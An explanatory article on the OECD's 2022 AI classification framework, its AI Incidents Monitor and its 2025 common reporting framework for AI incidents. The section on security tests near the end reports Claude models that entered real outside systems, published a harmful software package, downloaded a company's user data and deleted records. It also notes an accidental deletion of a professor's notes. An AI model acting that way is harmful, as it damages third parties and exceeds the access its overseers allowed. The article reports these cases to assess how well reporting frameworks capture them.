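# The OECD's AI classification framework and the work on incident reporting and computing power that followed it

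## The 2022 classification framework and the incident tracker it proposed (2020–2022)

The OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems is a structured questionnaire for describing an artificial intelligence (AI) system to policymakers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body through which mostly high-income countries compare and coordinate their policies, published it on 22 February 2022. Users fill in 37 fields, ranging from whom the system affects to how its model learns, to produce a profile that officials can compare with those of other systems. In the same document, the OECD announced that it would use the classification to build a common way of reporting AI incidents, which are roughly occasions when AI systems cause harm. It launched an AI Incidents Monitor in 2023 and published a 29-criterion reporting framework in 2025, which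 kept only some parts of the classification.

### The Principles, the Observatory and the experts

The framework grew out of the OECD AI Principles, which ministers of the member countries adopted on 22 May 2019. The legal text that contains them, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its five principles for everyone who develops or runs AI systems cover well-being and sustainable growth; human rights, fairness and privacy; transparency; robustness and safety; and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding, skills and international co-operation. Adherence to the Principles is a political commitment and is not legally binding. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had adhered by the time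 of the 2024 revision.

The OECD kept the Principles' definition of an AI system abstract so that it would not go out of date. In the 2019 wording, an AI system is a machine-based system that pursues given objectives by perceiving its environment through data, turning those perceptions into a model, and using the model to produce recommendations, predictions or decisions. That breadth is awkward for anyone writing rules. In a post introducing the first draft of the classification, the OECD pointed out that software for granting loans and software for suggesting films use essentially the same technology, but a mistake over a loan does far more damage.

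In February 2020 the OECD launched the OECD.AI Policy Observatory and the Network of Experts on AI, or ONE AI. The OECD's *A platform to share and shape AI policies* describes the observatory as a public website that combines a database of national AI policies with statistics, analysis and practical guidance. The classification framework has its own page there. The network had over 70 members in its first year, according to its first chair, the US State Department official Adam Murray, in *The OECD Network of Experts on AI*. Member governments, the European Commission and four stakeholder groups (business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community) nominated the members. One of the network's three working groups took on the classification, under Marko Grobelnik of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security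 and Emerging Technology, and Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, who had moved to Anthropic by the time the report came out.

The OECD (2022) credited over 60 experts in the report, with Karine Perset of its staff leading the drafting. The report's membership list adds a fourth co-chair, Sebastian Hallensleben of the German engineering association VDE. The experts were volunteers, and under the terms of reference that the OECD (2024) later set out for their network, expert groups are not official OECD bodies and do not issue guidance on its behalf. The framework has official standing because the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, which is made up of government delegates, approved the report on 13 January 2022.

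### Five dimensions and 37 criteria

The 2020 draft had four dimensions: Context, Data and Input, AI Model, and Task and Output. They follow the definition of an AI system, from the environment through the data and the model to the result. The final version has five dimensions because it replaced Context with People & Planet and Economic Context.

| Dimension | What it describes | Criteria | Bracketed criteria |
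|---|---|---|---|
| People & Planet | Users, the people the system affects, and effects on rights, well-being and jobs | 6 | 1 |
| Economic Context | Sector, business function, critical services, breadth of deployment | 6 | 1 |
| Data & Input | Origin, ownership, format and quality of the data | 9 | 4 |
| AI Model | Type of model, how it learns, how far people can understand its outputs | 11 | 5 |
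| Task & Output | What the system does, and with how much human involvement | 5 | 2 |

The last column refers to the 13 criteria that appear in curly brackets in the report, with the phrase "where objective and consistent information is available". The brackets signal that such information is often missing, for instance because a company treats it as a trade secret or because it is too early to assess a system's effects. The OECD treats the other 24 criteria as the basic set. Eleven of the 13 bracketed criteria are in the three technical dimensions. None of the 37 criteria covers the computing power behind a system.

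The OECD also separates AI "in the lab", which covers a system's conception and development before deployment, from AI "in the field", which covers its use and evolution afterwards. Only Data & Input, AI Model and Task & Output apply in the lab, while all five dimensions apply in the field. The developer of a facial recognition system, for example, can describe the training photographs before release, but whom the system affects, and whether those people can refuse, depends on how it is deployed. The OECD links the lab to risk management in advance and the field to risk management after the fact, and cautions that a system's classification can change as deployment widens or new data come in.

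Most criteria have a list of possible answers and a note on the relevant AI Principle. Autonomy has four levels, taken from aviation research. At the lowest level, the system only advises. At the second, it acts if a human agrees ("in the loop"). At the third, it acts unless a human vetoes ("on the loop"). At the highest, it acts without human involvement ("out of the loop"). The accompanying note singles out highly autonomous systems used in critical functions or in settings where they could put human rights at risk.

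### A credit-scoring system, classified

The first worked example is a system that helps a bank decide whether to lend. Under People & Planet, the users count as amateurs because bank employees are not AI specialists. The system affects consumers and the bank, and loan applicants cannot opt out. Its outputs may affect non-discrimination and the right to property. Under Economic Context, the sector is finance and insurance, deployment is broad, and a disruption would affect essential services.

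In the Data & Input answers, the system combines human-written rules with automatically collected records such as loan payments. The data are personal, proprietary and tied to identified individuals, and their quality is "unknown". Under AI Model, the system is a hybrid of rules and statistics, trained centrally, and whether users can understand its outputs is "context-dependent". Under Task & Output, its tasks are forecasting and reasoning with knowledge structures, and its autonomy is low.

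From this, a regulator can tell without seeing any code that a mature system is making consequential predictions about identified people who cannot avoid it. But the answers are less settled than they look in the tables. The report gives this type of system low autonomy, while the OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), the slides for the launch event, gives it medium autonomy, with a human "on the loop". At low autonomy, a bank employee has to approve each outcome, whereas at medium autonomy the outcome stands unless somebody steps in. The report also lists the data rights as personal and proprietary, while the slides list them as proprietary and public.

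### The June 2021 survey

The OECD already knew that people would disagree in this way. In June 2021 it opened a preliminary version of the framework to public consultation and invited people to classify one of seven example systems in an online survey. The systems were the credit scorer; AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go; a shopping recommender; a voice assistant; C-CORE, which finds icebergs in satellite images; CASTER, which predicts interactions between drugs; and a tool that rates the quality of face photographs. The OECD received over 850 surveys, but the published results use only the 151 that were complete. Of these respondents, 51 classified the recommender and only seven classified C-CORE.

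For each criterion the OECD calculated how consistently respondents gave the same answer, averaged across the systems. A few of the results:

| Criterion | Dimension | Possible answers | Average agreement | Uncertain or blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiability of personal data | Data & Input | 2 | 85% | no figure |
| Optionality | People & Planet | 2 | 78% | 25% |
| Level of autonomy | Task & Output | 3 | 56% | 10% |
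| Model-building | AI Model | 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Data quality and appropriateness | Data & Input | 3 | 52% | 17% |

The OECD concluded that respondents were "significantly better" at consistently classifying the People & Planet and Economic Context criteria than the more technical ones, and that they classified specific applications more consistently than general systems.

The first conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the number of possible answers varies between criteria. At least half of the respondents must choose the same answer when there are two options, but only a third must when there are three. The OECD allowed for this when it labelled agreement as high, medium or low, but the averages are not corrected for it. Among criteria with three possible answers, average agreement is still higher for the social and economic ones (about 67%) than for the technical ones (58%), but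 among criteria with two, both groups average about 75%. The survey results also give no agreement figure for eight of the 11 AI Model criteria. The rate of uncertain or blank answers does support the OECD's reading. It was highest on whether a model is generative (it produces new content) or discriminative (it sorts and labels), at 31%, and on model-building, at 27%. However, more than a fifth of respondents also gave no clear answer on two of the social and economic criteria, optionality and the business model.

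The second conclusion is better supported. Of the 24 rated criteria, agreement was high on 14 for the credit scorer and 11 for AlphaGo Zero, compared with 7 for the voice assistant and 4 for the recommender.

After the survey, the OECD reworded several questions and put brackets around criteria that respondents answered inconsistently, assuming that these required inside knowledge of the application. It applied the brackets unevenly, leaving them off autonomy and model-building, which scored 56%, but putting them on technical maturity, which scored 68%. Whether a criterion requires inside knowledge matters for incident reporting, because someone outside the company who reports a harm will usually know who suffered it and in what sector, but seldom how the model learned.

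### The trouble with GPT-3

A general-purpose model is harder still to classify. GPT-3, the text-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020, could in principle serve any sector of the economy, so the OECD classified a single application, creative writing. Even so, it listed the business function as "Any" and marked both the potential to displace human labour and the availability of evaluation methods as "TBD". At the launch, the OECD cautioned that nearly all the answers depend on the specific application. If a company used the same model to give medical advice, the sector would change, a disruption might affect an essential service, and the effects on health and rights would be quite different.

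The experts considered how to capture generality but found no single indicator for it. They suggested reading three criteria together: the scale of the data, how the developer provides and maintains the model, and whether the system combines several tasks. The classification has no other way to capture general-purpose systems, and all three criteria are bracketed, which means its designers expected users to have trouble filling them in.

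The framework was better suited to narrower uses. Two UK health bodies, the medicines regulator and the institute that assesses treatments for the health service, were already adapting its criteria to sort technologies for assessment. According to the launch slides, researchers in that work mapped 21 candidate frameworks against the standard domains of health technology assessment and found the OECD's the most complete.

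### Next steps: incidents and risk

The report's last chapter, "Next steps", describes the working group's plans to classify more real systems and find measurable proxies for subjective criteria such as effects on well-being. The group also planned a common framework for reporting AI incidents, which "would leverage the classification framework" and help make reports consistent across countries. The reporting framework would be part of a Global AI Incidents Tracker at the OECD. With contributions from partner institutions, the tracker would gather evidence on risks that had "materialised into incidents or near incidents".

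The OECD therefore linked classification to incident reporting explicitly in 2022. Its post announcing the framework also described the classification as a baseline for the common reporting framework, and a two-page summary (OECD, 2022) listed incident reporting among the classification's uses. The commitment is loose, though, because the "Next steps" chapter doesn't list which of the 37 criteria an incident report would need, set a timetable, or define an incident. It says the reporting framework should cover incidents, "especially those that are negative or harmful, or controversies", which leaves room for incidents that harm nobody. The group did have a working model to look at, since Helen Toner of the Georgetown center and Sean McGregor of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, had given it a presentation on the AI Incident Database (AIID), an existing public collection of such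 cases.

The third plan was a method for assessing risk. Policy makers already favoured rules that vary with risk, and the European Commission's draft AI Act had four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The OECD listed three typical criteria for assigning a level: how serious and probable the harm is, how many people the system affects, and how much choice they have about it. The second criterion matches breadth of deployment in the classification, and the third matches optionality. The classification has no field for the first, so a user can record that a system may affect human rights, but not how serious or likely the harm is.

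The group planned to take systems from clearly different risk categories, see which criteria helped tell them apart, and use evidence from the incident tracker to calibrate the criteria "in an empirical way where possible". For example, if harms clustered among systems that people cannot opt out of, optionality would deserve more weight. The plan has two requirements that the OECD did not state. Incident records would have to include the classification's fields, since nobody can test whether optionality predicts harm using records that leave it out. Somebody would also have to count the systems that caused no incident, because a failure rate cannot be calculated from a list of failures alone. The group's plan to classify more real systems might have supplied that count, but the chapter does not propose combining that work with the tracker.

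## From a shared definition to the AI Incidents Monitor (2022–2026)

Work on the incident tracker began five weeks after the OECD published the classification. On 29 March 2022, OECD staff and the co-chairs of the classification group met at an industry dialogue in Singapore with the country's digital regulator, two universities and 17 companies, including Google, Microsoft, the ride-hailing firm Grab and four banks. *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) lists no trade union, consumer group or civil society organisation among the participants.

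The classification group then tried to define an AI incident. Its members saw a first draft on 6 July 2022, which the OECD put to informal workshops on 19 July and 11 August, and discussions continued until October. Nine organisations contributed to the workshops, including the European Commission, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the AIID. Participants expected most reports to come from people whom AI had harmed, and feared that compulsory reporting would discourage companies from voluntarily reporting near misses. They also doubted that anyone could agree on a short definition of harm. Some wanted to count human rights violations as harm, while others objected that these can be hard to prove without tangible harm. In November 2022, the OECD presented government delegates with a working definition of an incident as an event where developing or using an AI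 system harmed people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights.

In January 2023 the OECD set up a separate Expert Group on AI Incidents. Its conceptual task was the common reporting framework, which first needed agreed definitions. Its applied task was AIM, which would collect real cases and serve as a "reality check" on those definitions. Several people from the classification work joined the group. Marko Grobelnik, who had co-chaired the classification group, became one of four co-chairs, alongside officials from the European Commission, NIST and the White House, and Karine Perset again led the drafting. The new group's papers credit the "former" classification group. In 2024 the OECD announced that its whole expert network would merge with that of the Global Partnership on AI, a separate international initiative.

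### Hazards, incidents and disasters

Other industries use the word "incident" in incompatible ways. Perset and colleagues found that in aviation an incident is less serious than an accident, and that the international scale for nuclear events uses "accident" only for level 4 and above. For the International Electrotechnical Commission, an incident that causes no harm is a near miss.

The expert group used harm to distinguish incidents from hazards. An early version of its scale had four levels: hazard, near miss, incident and serious incident. In the group's example, a self-driving car on sale with known defects was a hazard. If the car failed to stop at a junction, that was a near miss if nobody was hurt and an incident if it caused harm. The group later folded near misses into hazards because nobody could judge objectively how close an event had come to causing harm.

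Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the final wording in May 2024. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or other damage to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
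- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- damage to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to one of these harms. Each category has a serious version, and the most severe level is a disaster. The examples below are illustrative and do not come from the OECD.

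| Level | Harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | Plausible | A recruitment tool goes on sale with a known bias against women |
| Serious AI hazard | Plausible and serious | A driverless car runs a red light and narrowly misses a pedestrian |
| AI incident | Actual | A driverless car scrapes a parked van |
| Serious AI incident | Actual and serious | A driverless car kills a pedestrian |
| AI disaster | Serious, and a community may be unable to cope | A faulty AI controller cuts a region's electricity for weeks |

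The definition is broad enough to cover deliberate misuse, so a fraudster's deepfake counts even if the software worked as its maker intended. Harm can also occur before deployment. Perset and Aranda give the example of a developer who infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. Financial losses and damage to a company's reputation count as harm to property, and disinformation counts as a breach of fundamental rights.

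The OECD deliberately aligned its definition of a "serious incident" with the one in the European Union's AI Act. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act also covered events that "might have led" to serious harm, but the text the European Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024 covers only events that lead to it. The OECD's committee approved its definitions the next day. They go further than the Act by naming communities, labour rights and intellectual property.

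Each jurisdiction can decide what counts as "serious", which makes the definitions easier to adopt but means two countries could grade the same event differently. The paper also sets no threshold for "plausibly", and almost any AI system could plausibly harm someone.

The link to the classification is thin but explicit. Perset and Aranda write that hazards can arise at any stage of an AI system's lifecycle, "as modelled in" the 2022 framework. The stocktaking paper adds two examples, poor training data and a system that draws conclusions without human review. These correspond to the classification's criteria for data quality and autonomy, although that match is an inference from the two texts. The definitions work also added a way to record how bad a harm is, which the classification lacked. Its annex lists 11 dimensions of harm, including severity, geographic scale, reversibility and recurrence,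 and leaves the categories for each to later work.

### How AIM turns news into incidents

The OECD announced a beta version of AIM in the same week of 2023 as the stocktaking paper. It began with news because companies and governments don't disclose many incidents. The first version used traditional machine learning, and the OECD replaced this with large language models in November 2024. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the current process, which runs daily:

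1. Event Registry, a commercial news-monitoring service, groups articles about the same happening into "events". AIM retrieves the events tagged with concepts such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, discards events that look irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using Event Registry's summaries.
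3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an "incident" becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. If no article describes either, the event drops out.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and assigns labels such as harm type and country. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
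5. AIM converts the new summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and finds the ten existing entries with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two such lists point in the same direction. o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, AIM creates a new entry.

Users can filter the entries by country, industry, type of harm and other labels. The published method doesn't include human review of entries, whereas people review every case in the AIID.

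It is unclear how much news the AI Incidents Monitor draws on. The launch post gives 150,000 news sources and over one million stories a day, while the methodology, as it stood on 2 December 2026, gives over 150,000 articles a day. Since 150,000 refers to sources in one and daily articles in the other, one of the two may be a mistake.

The methodology is also inconsistent about the number of incidents and hazards identified, giving around 10 a day in one place and an average of 30 in another. The running total suggests a rate between the two. The front page of the OECD's *AIM* showed about 15,355 entries on 25 May 2026, and by 12 November the OECD was showing about 18,935, an increase of 3,580 in 171 days, or roughly 21 a day. Some of the increase may come from older cases, because the OECD is still reprocessing everything it collected before November 2024.

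### Which labels come from the classification

At launch, the OECD wrote that AIM's filters "mirror" the classification and that the filters for severity and harm type follow the stocktaking paper. But the filters mirror only three of the classification's five dimensions. The table matches AIM's labels to the classification and shows how many of the first 20 entries on AIM's front page on 12 November 2026 had each label.

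| Dimension | AIM label | Entries with the label |
|---|---|---|
| People & Planet | Affected stakeholders | 19 |
| Economic Context | Industry | 20 |
| Economic Context | Business function | 7 |
| Task & Output | AI system task | 16 |
| Task & Output | Autonomy level | 8 |
| Data & Input | None | – |
| AI Model | None | – |

All 20 entries also name the AI Principles at stake, which the classification mentions in its notes on each criterion.

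The OECD gives no reason for leaving out the two technical dimensions, but it probably did so because journalists, like other outsiders, seldom know much about a system's data or model.

The autonomy label is an example of the difficulty. AIM reuses the classification's scale, on which "human-in-the-loop" means that the system acts only if a person agrees. In one November entry, Anthropic's Claude accidentally deleted the lecture notes of a law professor in Chicago during a routine edit. AIM labels the incident human-in-the-loop, but its summary doesn't indicate whether the professor approved the deletion. Respondents to the OECD's 2021 survey had already disagreed about autonomy.

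The gaps also limit what the OECD can do with the data. AIM's entries have no label for optionality, so anyone carrying out the classification group's plan and testing it against real harms would have to go back to the original articles. The OECD later drew on AIM for *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), and AIM's labels now follow criteria from that framework.

### What AIM counts as a hazard

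AIM makes some obvious errors. In May 2026 it applied the label "AI incident" to a Brazilian system that warns motorcycle couriers about risky riding. The system had reduced accidents, but according to the automated explanation, "harm reduction to people" met the definition. By November AIM was ruling out a category called "Beneficial Use" in its explanations. This suggests the OECD had added a safeguard against this mistake, although the methodology still lists only incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

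Hazards are a more persistent problem. Seven of the 20 November entries are hazards, going by their explanations, and none is a near miss. The seven are a dispute over a US ban on Chinese data-centre components, Western concern about automated Chinese ports, a Bulgarian ombudsman's objection to a draft law, a forecast of German job losses, Norwegian limits on new data centres, and warnings from a police commissioner in Hyderabad and the governor of the Bank of England. Any of these might concern a real danger, but AIM can record a hazard when a central banker gives a speech about AI risk, even if no AI system has done anything new. The definition's loose wording, "plausibly", allows this, so the hazard category partly measures how much people talk about risk.

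AIM also makes little use of the severity scale. In May, the entries at the top of its front page were labelled only "AI incident" or "AI hazard". AIM gave a British pilot of driverless taxis and buses the ordinary hazard label even though it listed death among the possible harms, which should make the pilot a serious hazard under the OECD's own definition. The November entries have no severity label.

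AIM can also count an event more than once. It adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. For example, an entry dated 10 November 2026 concerns an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian health department website in June, which was in the news again because the prime minister had announced an AI safety regulator. If AIM also recorded the breach in June, it now has two entries for it.

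### What the trends show

The OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, said that media-reported incidents and hazards rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. AIM's growth between May and November 2026 works out at about 640 a month, though the comparison is rough because old cases were reprocessed. The OECD's *AI Incidents* describes the increase as "exponential". However, according to AIM's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

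Neither trend shows how often AI causes harm. AIM's count depends on how many harms occur and what fraction of them it records, and nobody knows that fraction. For AIM to record a harm, someone has to notice it and connect it to AI, an outlet has to publish the story, and the software has to recognise it. If newspapers assign more reporters to AI, the count rises even when the amount of harm stays the same. Dividing the count by the volume of AI news corrects for some of this, but the resulting share would fall if outlets published many more articles about new products, even if AI caused just as much harm. A true rate would also require the number of AI systems in use, which AIM doesn't have.

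The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 thematic clusters, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each cluster's share of coverage over time. Some shares are increasing, some are declining and others fluctuate. A theme's share can decline even as its number of reports rises, because the total has grown. For example, if a theme had made up 20% of the 92 monthly reports in 2022 and 10% of the 324 in 2025, its share would have halved while its monthly number rose from about 18 to 32.

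The AIID shows a similar rise. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that its reported incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. This is weak confirmation, however, because the AIID also relies on news coverage, and an analysis it published lists "incomplete counts" among its limitations.

### A test on harm to workers

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, examined whether a policymaker could use AIM or the AIID to study a single subject. AIM had a label for workers as affected stakeholders, and a search for US cases from January 2023 to 1 August 2024 returned 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports. The AIID had no such filter, so Ledford downloaded all 721 of its incidents and searched the articles for seven terms such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death". Ledford then read through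 the roughly 126 incidents that matched and found that only 57 qualified.

The gap between AIM's 600 worker incidents and the AIID's 57 is weak evidence of which collection is more complete, because the two totals cover different things. AIM had marked 35% of its worker incidents as "future threats", compared with 25% across the whole database, while Ledford excluded speculative harms from the AIID set. Removing the future threats would still leave about 390 worker incidents in AIM, but its worker label is also loose, covering engineers under pressure to build AI as well as people whose jobs AI changes or replaces.

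News coverage also skewed AIM's data towards some industries. Its worker incidents were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where workers were listed among those affected in 70% of the future threats. Hollywood strikes over AI received heavy coverage, and Ledford warns that such attention need not reflect how exposed an industry is. A warehouse worker pushed to exhaustion by scheduling software is less likely to make the news than a film star whose voice a company has copied. Journalists can also frame the same facts differently. When Amazon's experimental recruitment tool turned out to mark down women, some articles blamed sexist data and others presented the algorithm as better than human judgement.

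Ledford concludes that neither collection is detailed or reliable enough to support comprehensive policy on protecting workers. The AIM data predate the switch to language models, so the exact percentages may no longer hold, but AIM still depends on news.

### AIM at the end of 2026

The OECD has acknowledged this dependence from the start. Its launch post called media-reported incidents "only the tip of the iceberg", and the current methodology says that they are probably a subset of the total and that the OECD does not verify third-party information. In May 2026 the front page described AIM as an automated monitor of incidents and hazards "from public sources". By November it called AIM an "automated media discourse monitor", which is more accurate. AIM is still in beta after three years.

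The monitor also still has no way for the public to report an incident. In its 2023 stocktaking paper, the OECD promised an open submission process "in the future". In September 2025 it said the process was "currently being developed", in line with the common reporting framework, and the methodology still had the same sentence on 2 December 2026. The OECD also planned in 2023 to add court judgments and regulators' decisions, and this is still on its list of next steps.

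## The common reporting framework and what it kept from the classification (2024–2026)

The common reporting framework is a list of 29 criteria for describing an AI incident or hazard, and AIM's planned submission form will use them as its questions. The expert group on incidents discussed drafts at four meetings in 2024, the Global Partnership on AI approved the text on 13 December, and the OECD published it early in 2025. The OECD wanted countries to share a format before they built their own reporting schemes, because it expected that aligning the schemes afterwards would be expensive.

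### From 88 candidates to 29 criteria

The OECD drew on four sources. Two came from its own work on AI: the classification framework, with 37 criteria, and AIM, which then had 27. The AIID supplied two taxonomies with 88 criteria between them. The fourth source, the OECD's Global Portal on Product Recalls, is not specific to AI. It gathers recall notices from 47 jurisdictions and describes each one with 16 criteria, such as the hazard and the possible injuries. The OECD hoped incident reports would, like recall notices, help countries spot safety problems early and warn each other.

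The four sources contain 168 criteria by the OECD's counts. The OECD reduced these to 88 candidates, presumably by merging those that overlapped, although it doesn't describe this step. It sorted the candidates into eight dimensions, five of which it explicitly took from the classification.

The OECD then chose ten "recurrent" criteria, including affected stakeholders, sector and country, because they appeared in at least three of the four sources. It added 19 "complementary" criteria because it judged that they supplied important details. The OECD also mentions feedback from policymakers and AI experts as part of the selection in its post about the framework, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*.

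| Dimension | Criteria in the 2022 classification | Candidates | Criteria in the reporting framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| People & Planet | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Economic Context | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| Data & Input | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| AI Model | 11 | 15 | 3 |
| Task & Output | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| *Five inherited dimensions* | *37* | *51* | *13* |
| Incident metadata | – | 14 | 9 |
| Harm details | – | 17 | 4 |
| Other information | – | 6 | 3 |
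| *All dimensions* | *37* | *88* | *29* |

The two social and economic dimensions went from 12 criteria to seven, while the three technical ones went from 25 to six. Comparing the two lists suggests that only ten of these 13 remaining criteria have a recognisable counterpart in the classification. The other three cover the AI Principles at stake and whether the incident is linked to the training data or to the model.

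The reporting framework keeps none of the classification's nine data criteria in its original form. A reporter can tick a box to link the incident to the training data and explain briefly, but no criterion covers where the data came from, whether they identify people or how good they are. The framework also drops the model's type, how it learns and its transparency, along with optionality, which the classification group had hoped to test against real harms.

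The selection rule offers a simpler explanation for the loss of technical criteria than the 2021 survey does. A criterion had to appear in at least three of the four sources to count as recurrent. The recalls portal describes consumer products in general, and AIM had no labels for data or models, so a criterion on either subject could appear in at most two. It could only get in as a complementary criterion. The survey, in which respondents struggled with the technical criteria, may have influenced the experts' judgement there, but this is only an inference, because the OECD doesn't make that connection.

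### The answer lists from 2022

The OECD cites the classification as the source of the answer options for five criteria in the reporting framework. These citations are the clearest documented links between the two frameworks.

| Criterion | What changed between 2022 and 2025 |
|---|---|
| Affected stakeholders | Researchers and "other vulnerable or marginalised groups" are gone, though children remain. Trade unions, civil society and the general public are new. |
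| Business function | The same 14 functions remain. |
| Breadth of deployment | The four levels remain, but the example of "broad" is now a sector or country. In 2022 it was one sector across several countries. |
| Task | "Organisation/recommenders" replaces personalisation, and content generation becomes a task. |
| Autonomy | The four levels remain, but the reporter now gives the system's maximum level. |

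All five lists now include "other". The change to autonomy helps with systems that ask permission for some actions but not others. Content generation also has a more sensible place than it did in 2022, when the OECD treated it as an example of a composite system that combined forecasting and recognition. That was an awkward description of a text generator even then.

### What a reporter must fill in

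Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- how the AI system is related to the incident
- information about the submitter
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm.

The first five are metadata and the other two are harm details. None belongs to an inherited dimension, so a valid report need not classify the AI system. It can also omit the date, the country, the system's name and the company that made it. Country is one of the recurrent criteria, so appearing in most of the sources was enough for a criterion to be included in the framework but did not make it mandatory.

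The criterion on how the system relates to the incident is the most analytical of the seven. Three of its options are direct: the system was the main cause, contributed to the incident, or failed to act when it should have. The indirect options are overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. Reporters can choose more than one option. Oddly, they can also do this for severity, so they can tick both "hazard" and "disaster".

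### A report on a credit-scoring system

Suppose a consumer organisation discovers that a bank's credit-scoring system is wrongly refusing loans to people from mostly minority neighbourhoods. It could complete the mandatory part like this:

- **Title:** Credit-scoring system refuses loans to residents of minority neighbourhoods
- **Description:** Applicants from four postcodes are refused far more often than people elsewhere with similar incomes and repayment records.
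- **Relation to the incident:** Direct cause
- **Submitter:** A caseworker at a consumer organisation, with an email address
- **Supporting material:** Refusal letters and a comparison of approval rates
- **Severity:** Incident
- **Type of harm:** Economic; human or fundamental rights

This is enough for an official to understand the complaint. But the official could not find the complaint by searching for incidents in banking, and the report would still be valid if the description left out the bank's name. The 13 inherited criteria supply much of the missing information.

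| Criterion | Possible answer | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Affected stakeholders | Consumers; other (minority residents) | Who bore the harm |
| Human rights | Yes: discrimination | A reason to involve the equality regulator |
| AI Principles | Fairness | A link to the policy commitment at stake |
| Industry | Finance and insurance | The regulator responsible |
| Business function | Sales; customer service | A distinction from, say, the bank's hiring software |
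| Critical functions | Financial services | The essential service affected |
| Breadth of deployment | Narrow: one company | The likely reach of the problem |
| Training data | Yes: biased past lending decisions | A possible cause |
| AI model | Yes: it relies on postcodes | A feature to investigate or remove |
| Usage rights | Fee-based licence | A hint that other banks may use the same product |
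| Multiple AI systems | Not ticked | No sign that another system contributed |
| Task | Forecasting | Comparison with other predictive systems |
| Maximum autonomy | Low | A bank employee had to approve each refusal |

The consumer organisation could answer most of the first seven from the applicants' letters, but it would be guessing at most of the last six. The bank could answer those, but the framework wouldn't require it to. The answer on autonomy also affects the mandatory part, because if employees approved refusals without checking them, the reporter should add "overreliance" to "direct cause".

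The result is less detailed than the profile of a credit-scoring system that the OECD drew up in 2022. It has no place to record that applicants cannot opt out or that the quality of the data is unknown. But one of the new harm criteria lets the reporter enter the number of people affected, which the classification could not record for an actual case.

### Four incidents during security tests

The credit scorer is the sort of system the classification's designers had in mind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a harder case, in which four of the company's Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Another downloaded a real company's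 user data and deleted records.

Parts of the form work well here. Severity is at least "incident", the harm includes property damage, and the affected stakeholders are businesses. Autonomy is "high", since each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work without human intervention.

The relation between system and incident is harder to classify. "Human error" explicitly covers incorrect configuration, and in July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had been biased in how they read evidence that their surroundings were real. It would now make sense to add "direct cause", but the OECD defines this as a malfunction or erroneous output, which poorly describes a model that pursues its assigned task by harmful means. The framework also has no field to show that a report revises an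 earlier one.

The breadth of deployment criterion fits these incidents badly because the tests took place before release. The nearest option is "pilot project", which suggests a small group of users. The classification distinguished AI "in the lab" from AI "in the field", but the reporting framework has no criterion for this, so the most important circumstance of these incidents, that they happened in testing before release, would appear only in the free text.

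It is also unclear how many reports Anthropic should file. Anthropic counts four incidents made up of seven runs, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The OECD's definition of an incident includes a "series of events", so one, four or seven reports could be defensible. Countries that counted differently would have totals that could not be compared, even if they used identical forms.

An incident can be reported only after someone notices it. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts but missed the fourth incident, which occurred in January and was discovered only in August. The framework includes the date an incident first occurred but not the date it was discovered, so it could not show this delay.

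### Critics and alternatives

Other researchers start from the institution that receives the reports. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed the literature and studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. They identify seven choices for a designer:

- the policy goal
- who submits and receives reports
- which types of incident to report
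- whether harm must already have occurred
- how to enforce reporting
- whether reporters can be anonymous
- what happens after a report.

Under the OECD's framework, anyone may report, and hazards count as well as incidents. The framework leaves enforcement and follow-up to each country. It has no option for an anonymous report, since information about the submitter is mandatory and the details listed include an email address and affiliation. This is awkward because an employee who wants to report a problem at an AI company may be the only person able to fill in the technical criteria, and also has the most to lose by being identified. A national scheme could keep the employee's name confidential.

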